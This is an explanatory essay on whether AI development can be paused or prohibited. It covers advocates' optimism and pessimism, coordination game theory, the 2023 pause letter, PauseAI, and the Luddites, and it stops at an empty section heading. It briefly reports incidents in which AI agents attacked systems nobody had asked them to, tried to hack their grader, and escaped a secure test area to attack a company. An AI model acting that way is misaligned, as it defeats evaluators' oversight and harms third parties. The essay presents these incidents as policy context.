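# Can AI Development Be Stopped? Optimism and Pessimism Among Advocates of a Halt, and the Record of Past Attempts to Stop Technologies

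## What it would mean to stop AI, and what people disagree about

A halt to artificial intelligence (AI) development is any deliberate stop, temporary or permanent, to building more capable AI. Researchers and campaigners have publicly argued for one since at least 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies made a smaller request, saying that development should slow down. Critics doubt that a halt would be wise, and many people, including some who would welcome one, doubt that it is possible.

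The case for a halt usually starts from alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers have only imperfect methods for this, and a very capable system with the wrong aims might escape human control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, Anthropic, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

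People could also use a system that works as intended to carry out cyberattacks or bioterrorism. Faster development makes both dangers worse. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI that then helps build the next generation. Left unchecked, this process could move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results.

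### Pause, prohibition and pacing

A pause is a halt intended to end after a set time or once a stated condition is met. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate, describes proposals that differ in their timing and conditions. One was to pause just before AI became dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, and to stay paused only as long as the more careful developers kept their lead over rivals. Another was to pause until governments had set up a regulator to examine new models, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

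A prohibition is a legal ban with no end date, though the law may name conditions for lifting it. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning it, objects that nobody can ban something that does not exist. That objection seems hasty, because governments banned human cloning although no one had cloned a human.

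Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping development. Amodei, who favours it, writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". People who want a halt object to it for this reason. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants the car stopped, at first took pacing to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, then changed the figure to 85 after Amodei put numbers on the proposal.

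Someone who calls a halt impossible may be picturing a permanent worldwide ban, while the advocate they are arguing with wants an eighteen-month pause. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, said afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, and that many opponents were opposing something different from what supporters had in mind.

### Four tests of feasibility

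A halt is feasible only if someone can start it, the parties keep to it, and they have some way to check on one another. They may also have to end it without doing damage. A proposal can do well on some of these requirements and badly on others.

Any company could slow its own work tomorrow, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for restraint in principle. It rates the chances of domestic regulation as comparatively good, though still poor in absolute terms, and places the hardest questions at the international level.

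A halt would come under pressure from countries that never joined and from technical progress. Participants can refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries, but this works only until they make good enough chips of their own. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, now takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the amount needed for any given capability, so a rule that catches every dangerous project today will miss some later. In 2023, Alexander tested this with a forecasting tool that projected transformative AI in 2040. Even severe worldwide limits on compute delayed the projected date only to 2070. The dates have aged, but people still draw different conclusions from a thirty-year delay. Some conclude that a halt must fail, while others see a generation of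 extra time.

How compliance can be verified depends on what the parties have promised. Large training runs need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can in principle count and monitor. But Nora Belrose, an opponent of pausing, expected illegal laboratories to operate inside the participating countries using hardware rented from outside them. A promise about how a company uses its models internally is harder to verify because outsiders can see much less. For pacing, Amodei therefore proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, similar to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

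How a pause would end gets less attention than it deserves. If chips keep improving while training is halted, unused potential builds up (an "overhang"), and companies could exploit it all at once when the halt lifts. A halt with loopholes makes this worse. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay, warns that a ban on large training runs alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms and accumulate hardware, so that an "unpause" might bring much faster progress than if nobody had paused. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, raises the opposite fear, that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. How bad that would be depends on what one expects of a world without advanced AI. Alexander estimated about a 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50 per cent chance of disaster or steep decline within a century without it, so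 he favoured short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent stop.

### Two kinds of optimism

An "optimist" about AI can mean someone who expects developers to make advanced AI safe in time, or someone who expects rival companies or states to coordinate by all holding back, even though each could gain by going ahead alone. These beliefs are separate, and each combination of them favours a different policy.

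| | Rivals can agree to hold back | Rivals cannot agree to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers can make advanced AI safe in time** | Develop it cooperatively, under common safety standards | Stay ahead of less careful rivals and use the lead for safety work |
| **Developers cannot make it safe in time** | Halt development worldwide | No good option: buy time, and keep looking for a technical solution |

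Three of these policies roughly match strategies that Martin, Bullock and Katzke compare in *Analysis of global AI governance strategies*. They favor cooperative development when alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. They think seeking a strategic advantage makes more sense when cooperation looks unlikely, but that it is inherently the riskiest of the three. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but they consider it the least viable option.

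People's positions in this table can change. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies should deny autocracies the chips they need, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. That position is close to the top right. By September he wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits and governments to try to do the same with authoritarian states, which is a step to the left.

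The options in the bottom right corner are bleak. A leading company could still give up its own lead, and a state could sabotage its rivals' chip industries at the risk of a wider conflict. Others keep looking for a technical solution that they half suspect does not exist. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, grants that this is rational for anyone who believes the choice is between solving an impossible problem and certain death, but thinks they are mistaken about the choice.

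Most advocates of a halt are in the bottom left, pessimistic about solving alignment in time but optimistic about coordination. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that people optimistic about alignment oppose pausing, and that the two camps differ far more in their predictions than in their values. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the less likely safe alignment seems, the stronger the case for containing the technology. But a campaign for a halt makes no sense to someone who is equally pessimistic about coordination. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds both pessimism about alignment and hope for coordination in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects catastrophe and sees unprecedented global cooperation as the only way to avoid it. People who think alignment can be solved, but not at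 the present speed of AI development, have reason to want a pause, while those who think alignment is hopeless have reason to want a prohibition.

A campaign to halt AI can be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *s*, that success would cut the risk of catastrophe from *p* to *r*, and that failure would raise the risk by *c*. The campaign then reduces risk on balance if *s*(*p* − *r*) is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*. With invented figures of 50 per cent for *p*, 10 per cent for *r* and 5 per cent for *s*, the left side is two percentage points, so the attempt is worth making unless failure adds more than about 2.1 points of risk. Warnings about partial pauses matter so much because they concern the size of *c*. If a failed halt does no harm, even a pessimist about coordination should probably try. But if it burdens careful developers and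 leaves reckless ones free, an attempt with a small chance of success may be worse than no attempt.

### The argument that AI is inevitable

Some people put *s* at zero. They argue that advanced AI promises enormous economic and military rewards, and that so many companies and states can pursue them that if one developer holds back, another will gain them instead. The knowledge of how to build it also can't be unlearned. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" on these grounds. Amodei argued that the method is simple, so if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, because there would be no way to enforce a halt on them. Amodei added that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest measures were struggling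 to overcome political obstacles.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, generalise this into a claim about history. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They point out that inventions tend to arrive soon after they become possible, and that two people often make the same one independently. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic, independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They argue that societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Human cloning is not an exception, on this argument, because it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

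Barnett and his co-authors also concede that delay may be possible. This makes their argument much weaker as an objection to a pause, since the purpose of a pause is delay. Borretti similarly argues that almost anything will happen eventually, so calling superintelligence inevitable does not mean that anyone must build it this decade. Borretti also sees few actors at the frontier, where progress costs hundreds of billions of dollars and only the United States and China are competing.

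Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could refute the historical claim, because if a society leaves a technology unbuilt, the determinist can always reply that its advantage was not decisive or that its time has not yet come. Maas adds that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they abandoned, such as radiological "death dust", so the record looks more one-sided than it was. Maas still doesn't think this justifies high hopes about AI, because some of the abandoned projects offered no profit until the end of a long and uncertain development process, while AI companies earn money at every stage.

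Another reply is that believing an outcome is inevitable helps bring it about. *AI madness meets holistic intelligence* quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who said in 2025 that if the builders and their investors all think the race inevitable, "it co-creates the inevitability". Companies build because they expect others to, investors fund them, and legislators see no point in writing a law. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found the last of these steps in the transcripts of six US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses described AI as a genie already out of the bottle, one senator used the same image, and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". The transcripts show that the belief was present and that Blumenthal reasoned from it, but they don't establish that the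 Senate would otherwise have acted, and his forecast may simply have been correct.

How much a change of belief could achieve depends on what the rivals want. If each would prefer that both stop, and races only for fear that the other will not, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and both will stop once each trusts the other to do so. But if each would still rather race when the other has stopped, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone achieves nothing and an agreement needs inspections and penalties. Borretti thinks that the United States and China are in something like an assurance game, because neither gains by building a machine that destroys them both. That holds only if both governments believe in the danger. Pessimism about alignment, if it spreads to all the rivals, is therefore a reason for some optimism about coordination, and this may be the best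 explanation of how advocates of a halt hold both views.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even willing governments face a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then businesses have invested, people have arranged their lives around the technology, and those who profit from it will defend it.

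AI fits the pattern closely. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn far more from the models, but the companies that made them were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations. The proposal to pause just before AI becomes dangerous is meant to avoid acting too early or too late, but its weakness is that nobody may recognise the right moment.

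Collingridge's 1980 book proposes remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, so that a society never depends on one, and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of regulation and finds a better record than the dilemma suggests. Industrial countries have managed many technological risks well, including those of civil aviation and nuclear power, partly because most of the danger lay in a fairly small number of facilities run by competent organisations. The training of frontier models is somewhat similar. But the article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to regulate, which describes AI once it is in general use. It also notes that regulators have usually arrived late and then caught up. That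 works only where the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible, and people who want a halt think the harm from advanced AI could be both.

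## The 2023 call for a six-month pause, and how hopeful its successors are

### The letter and the six months after it

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public, on 14 March 2023. In a letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), said that the pause must be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

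Work on weaker systems could continue. The laboratories would spend the six months writing common safety rules, and independent experts would audit their compliance. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of compute, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they used, and replied, "That point is now."

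Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Some of the early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

The Future of Life Institute's staff had written the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains why the staff thought a pause could work. They argued that only a handful of developers could train such large models, so few had to agree, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. They believed that these companies would like a pause themselves and kept going because of competitive pressure, which a joint public commitment would relieve. They admitted that the regulation they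 wanted would take longer than six months, and they mainly hoped that the companies would use the time to coordinate.

The companies' behaviour counts against this theory. If their leaders had wanted only an assurance that the others would stop too, they could have said so in response to the letter, but none of the leading laboratories did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he made no commitment to a joint pause. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July, and that month Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company.

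Nothing released in those six months clearly surpassed GPT-4, but that doesn't show that the companies paused. The letter called for a pause in training, and outsiders couldn't see what the companies were training.

The closest thing to a concession came in September 2023, when Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Senator Sanders's office, which is promoting a bill to ban superintelligence, notes that Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025 and complains that none of the three has done anything meaningful to honour them. Sanders is not neutral, but each company does decide for itself whether it has met its own condition for stopping, so such a promise does little to reassure its rivals.

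The letter's failure is weak evidence about halts in general, because the institute could not reward companies for stopping, penalize them for continuing, or inspect them. It does show that a public appeal was not enough, even with tens of thousands of signatures and only a few companies to persuade.

### From a letter to a movement

The campaigners who came next tried to change what voters and governments wanted. PauseAI, the best-known group, began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, and a year later it organised simultaneous protests in thirteen countries. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, had an organised presence in more than fifteen countries, and had enough funding to last until October 2026. They mention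 thousands of supporters and volunteers. An undated PauseAI page gives smaller, more exact figures of just over 2,000 members in its online chat group and about 100 volunteers.

Its protests are small but growing. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people joined a London march on 28 February 2026, and called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. An independent report, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, also estimated about 300 at the peak, but called this tiny compared with London's big marches for other causes. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people on 21 November. That is more than three times the February turnout. Turnout varies a great deal, though. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that nearly 200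 people marched there in March, but Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, found only about two dozen protesters at a technology conference in the city in September.

The San Francisco campaign Stop the AI Race makes a more careful demand than the 2023 letter did. It wants the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to a pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined the campaign's July march because of this wording and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. A company that makes the promise gives up nothing unless its rivals make it too, so fear of falling behind is no reason to refuse. A refusal would therefore show the public that the company either doubts that anyone could verify a pause or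 would rather race even if everyone else stopped.

Other groups have joined for other reasons. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, a nurses' union and several climate groups among the partners for the "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October 2026. On 5 December hundreds of people marched to Downing Street with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion, and their complaints included the energy that data centres use. Allies like these make the movement larger, but they may settle for something other than a halt, such as cleaner data centres. Da Rui and Fournes want to keep their own movement focused on catastrophic risk and are wary of general hostility to AI, partly because they think it sometimes turns into violence.

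In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Replacing a fixed pause with a conditional prohibition avoids the question of what six months could achieve, but raises the question of how anyone would show that the conditions had been met. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how scientists could prove superintelligence safe without building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, he thinks the prohibition would end with a consortium of governments building it in an official institution, which he considers the worst possible way to do it. Supporters can answer that much of the evidence could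 come from weaker systems, but they would still need to say who judges it.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 legislators in both the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. By then, world leaders at the United Nations were also calling for pacing. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on the institute's behalf but asked for practical solutions to match the urgency.

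### What the polls can support

Advocates often cite public opinion as a reason for hope. In a poll of Americans that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent favoured the existing unregulated development. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites earlier surveys in which nearly 70 per cent favoured a pause and more than 60 per cent favoured a treaty banning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

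Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the people who did not choose unregulated development presumably include some with no opinion and some who want a well-regulated race. The 64 per cent is better evidence, but the condition about safety makes that proposal easy to accept. A question that mentioned delayed medical treatments, or China going ahead alone, might well get a different answer.

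A more serious weakness is that people can support something without caring much about it. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. Da Rui and Fournes built their strategy around this problem. A legislator who acts against a growing industry suffers politically, and a poll does not make up for that. Letters and visits from constituents might, if those constituents will remember the issue at the next election.

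Da Rui and Fournes think that an international pause needs five things:

- a visible public mandate
- agreement among influential people that a pause is the responsible course
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
- a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
- the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action

PauseAI works on the first, third and last of these, and leaves the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations. The plan relies on a crisis, which Da Rui and Fournes expect to bring a brief surge of mass participation, and they want an organisation in place before it comes. On this view, supporters of a halt could be few now and still succeed later. Relying on a future crisis also makes their optimism hard to test, since failure at any given time may only mean that the crisis has not yet arrived.

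### Grounds for hope and despair

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, had publicly despaired a year before the letter. In a blog post of 1 April 2022, he announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that his readers should work to improve the odds of survival anyway. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, so doubling tiny odds counted for as much as doubling respectable ones. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, some readers were unsure how seriously to take him, but he was just as pessimistic in his other writing that year.

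Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. MIRI had worked on the technical problem of alignment for about two decades, but in January 2024 it announced that it would now put policy and public communication first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues to a general audience that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt. Yudkowsky and Soares still thought a halt unlikely, but more likely than solving alignment in time.

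Holly Elmore, who later led the separate organisation PauseAI US, found new hope in 2023. She had feared for years that alignment research would come too late, and since she was not a technical researcher, she saw nothing she could do about it. When the public and politicians began to listen to talk of a pause, she left her job in animal welfare to campaign for one. She was puzzled that people who had recently resigned themselves to extinction now raised objections. Part of the explanation may be that people could imagine a good law when nobody expected one, but had to consider what real legislatures produce once a law became possible. Others had never shared the despair. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 5 per cent, and worries that governments could use control over AI to establish a lasting tyranny, has a coherent reason to oppose a halt.

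PauseAI's feasibility page gives the most hopeful account. Its best argument is that governments could control the supply of the most advanced chips at a few points, because one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The page also cites several treaties, including those on biological weapons and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

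Other arguments on the page have become less convincing. PauseAI wrote that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, could pause the most advanced work because China and everyone else were far behind, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. It also suggested that a pause would face little opposition from lobbyists or users because it would not affect existing products. But companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the next generation of models have a strong reason to lobby against a pause.

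PauseAI makes a stronger argument when it warns against "overconfidence of our powerlessness". Da Rui and Fournes, like Tristan Harris, describe the belief that a pause is impossible as self-fulfilling.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, bases his hope on governments' self-interest. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, he argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He therefore wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it everywhere. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, cites damage to the ozone layer as a precedent, a threat that ended when countries quickly acted together. Like Borretti's argument about the United States and China, this can persuade only governments that believe in the danger.

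Miotti also disagrees with da Rui and Fournes about timing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup (Fortune, 2026). Many advocates hope that such a "warning shot" will frighten governments into action before a worse incident happens. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) says governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Nobody can guarantee that a larger incident will be survivable.

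Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ask for less. They told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want superintelligence to arrive over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, to give society time to prepare.

### Ambition for machines, resignation about people

Much of the thinking behind these campaigns appeared before the letter, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay by Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI. Grace describes a strange pattern among people who feared extinction. They had been willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, because the task was important and they thought they were clever enough. When that proved too hard and someone suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, they objected that it would be delusional to expect to coordinate so many people. In technical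 work, Grace writes, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts". She asks why people should be less ambitious about coordination.

She suspects several reasons. Many of these people love technology and find it painful to look like Luddites. Some have friends at AI companies, and campaigning for a slowdown feels like attacking a friend's life's work. The phrase "slowing down AI" makes people think of sabotage or world government, so they miss more ordinary options, such as a funder backing different research or a lab publishing less.

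Grace also notices that people tend to treat every force as either zero or infinite. They talk as though a halt that can't last forever would last no time at all, and they call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. But a rule that catches most projects, or a delay of a few years, has some value, which people need to estimate before dismissing it.

Coordination can also be easier than a treaty among enemies. Grace gives the example that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, which no agency has to enforce because almost nobody wants to eat it. If advanced AI really would kill the people who built it, accurate information might achieve much of what people expect a treaty to achieve. Social disapproval can achieve some of the rest, in the way that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street even though many people think they look better than modern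 ones.

I would put more weight on the difference between the two tasks than Grace does.

A small group can work on alignment without anyone's permission, while a halt needs the consent of people who expect to profit from continuing. In this respect AI differs from eating sand, which has never made anyone rich. Her argument works best against people who dismissed the idea without examining it, and she claims little more than that. She has no firm view on which measures to take, but thinks the first guess about whether to try some should be "a strong 'probably'".

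The essay seems to have changed minds. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, later guessed that it had been very influential, and he noticed a large shift towards slowing AI among the people around him at about that time. He thought most of its arguments were good, but he came to think that his early hesitation had been partly right, because campaigners had started to use whatever arguments worked. Many of these arguments, about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, would count equally against technologies that have done much good. He thought alliances with people who held these concerns were probably still worthwhile, but he worried that allies start to absorb one another's beliefs. The mixed coalition behind the 2026 walkout makes this a practical problem for the movement.

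The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a fuller defence of restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published in March 2026. He argues that opponents who accept that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, but still reject slowing down, are planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments at least to develop the ability to stop, in case the evidence becomes more worrying.

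Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show how the race could be an assurance game. In the example, your country has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and your rival has a 60 per cent chance. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 per cent. If the rival is certain to rush, you have reason to rush too, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world that your country leads has a value of 1, and a world in which neither side dominates has a value of *m*. When the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9*m* and rushing is worth 0.5, so holding back is better if *m* is more than about 0.56, meaning that a government values a shared future at little more than half of outright victory.

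The figures are only illustrative, and Carlsmith warns that reality may be worse. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush ahead no matter what others do, and wouldn't want an agreement. He also sees better algorithms as a practical barrier, because inspectors can't easily find a few researchers with a better training method, and each improvement makes any hidden chips more powerful.

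Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would give up on technical safety and campaign only for a halt. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* comes close to that view and calls for an immediate global pause. Carlsmith replies that someone has to use the time a halt provides, and that if it lasts only a few years, the world will need safe systems when it ends. A halt that allows safety research is harder to design than one that stops everything, because inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, and countries may have to share secrets with rivals to approve each new step. He also fears that international control would concentrate power. He supports a serious effort at restraint, but accepts that the available versions could turn out worse than continuing development, even if some risk of misalignment remains.

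### How likely success has to be

The earlier test of whether a campaign is worth attempting can be rearranged to show the lowest chance of success that justifies it. With new letters, let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if nobody attempts a halt, *b* the chance after an attempt that fails, and *s* the chance after one that succeeds. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q* is worthwhile when

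*q* > (*a* − *b*)/(*s* − *b*).

The numerator is the damage done by failing, and the denominator is the difference between success and failure. The table shows the ratio for some invented figures.

| Outlook | *a* | *b* | *s* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hopeful without a halt, failure costs 5 points | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Fairly hopeful without a halt, failure costs 1 point | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.90 | about 5% |
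| Even odds without a halt, failure costs 2 points | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.90 | about 5% |
| Even odds without a halt, failure costs 10 points | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 20% |

Someone with the outlook in the third row could rationally join a campaign they think has a 90% chance of failing, but should stay out if a failed attempt would lose ten points. Two people who agree about the odds of a halt can therefore disagree about whether to try for one, and many arguments over "realism" might go better if they were about *b*.

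The formula also explains how Yudkowsky could despair and still campaign. Someone who expects near-certain catastrophe has almost nothing to lose by trying. The chance of a good outcome can't fall below zero, so the threshold can never exceed *a*/*s*. For someone who gives humanity a 1 per cent chance without a halt and a 50 per cent chance with one, that limit is 2 per cent.

PauseAI makes a similar argument under the heading "Decision theory says: try it anyways", and adds that even an unsuccessful campaign draws money and attention to safety work. If that is right, *b* may be higher than *a*, in which case a campaign is worthwhile however small its chance of success. But the backlash or badly designed treaty that concerns Carlsmith would lower *b*. Campaigners could also do other work, so *a* should be the chance of a good outcome if they used their time on the best alternative. If technical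 research would raise *a* from 0.50 to 0.52 in the third row, the threshold doubles to almost 10 per cent.

### Hopeful and frightening messages

Campaigners also have to decide how frightening to be, since a dire warning may rouse people or persuade them that nothing can help. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters at Downing Street in September 2026 used a warning from an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

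The best evidence comes from other subjects. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with 27,372 people, mostly from studies of health messages. Frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaging about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the threat. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven approaches to climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased information sharing on social media the most, by about 12 per cent. But none of the eleven approaches increased the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it.

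A halt to AI is a less familiar idea than stopping smoking or cutting emissions, so these results may not fully apply to it. But they suggest that fear can spread a message quickly without recruiting the people PauseAI most needs, who will write to a legislator and come back for the next meeting. Campaigners who predict extinction would do well to give their audience a specific task in the same speech.

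## Breaking machines and redesigning them: the Luddites and the Lucas Plan

People who want to halt AI are often called Luddites, and Katja Grace suspected that dislike of the name puts some of them off the idea. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and they chose their targets more carefully than the word suggests. In 1976, workers at the British company Lucas Aerospace instead gave their managers designs for products they would rather make. Both cases bear on the common advice that critics of AI would achieve more by helping to design it than by complaining about it.

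### What the Luddites attacked

The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, mostly in village workshops. The trade had used such frames for about two centuries, and the knitters accepted them. They objected to "wide" frames, which produced large pieces of cheap fabric that workers cut up and sewed into stockings. They also objected to merchants who employed "colts", people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Both practices lowered wages and, as Binfield (2004) explains in *Writings of the Luddites*, gave the trade a reputation for shoddy goods.

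In the first protests, in early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled frames without breaking them. They removed the jack-wires that the frames needed to work and left them in local churches, to be returned when the merchants paid fair prices. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, recounts that the merchants refused, and a crowd smashed about sixty frames there in March. At a merchant's house in Bulwell that November, attackers destroyed all the wide frames but left the standard ones alone, even though one of their own men had just died in the fighting. Some later attacks did hit standard frames if the people working them were accepting reduced wages or were women, because the Luddites wanted to keep their trade for skilled men.

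In Yorkshire the leading Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They attacked shearing frames, which did the same job but required less skill to operate. In Lancashire the main target was the steam-powered loom, and the crowds often included people rioting over the price of food. The croppers came closer than the Nottinghamshire knitters to wanting a ban on a machine, because no change in pay or apprenticeship would have made the shearing frame harmless to them.

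Many Luddites thought the law was on their side. On 1 January 1812 the framework knitters issued a declaration, *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, which claimed that a charter from Charles II gave them the power to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. The Luddites took their name from Ned Lud, who, according to the legend that Randall (2006) retells, was an apprentice whose knitting was too loose. When he was told to "square his needles", he took the instruction literally and, in most versions, used a hammer.

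### Why they broke machines

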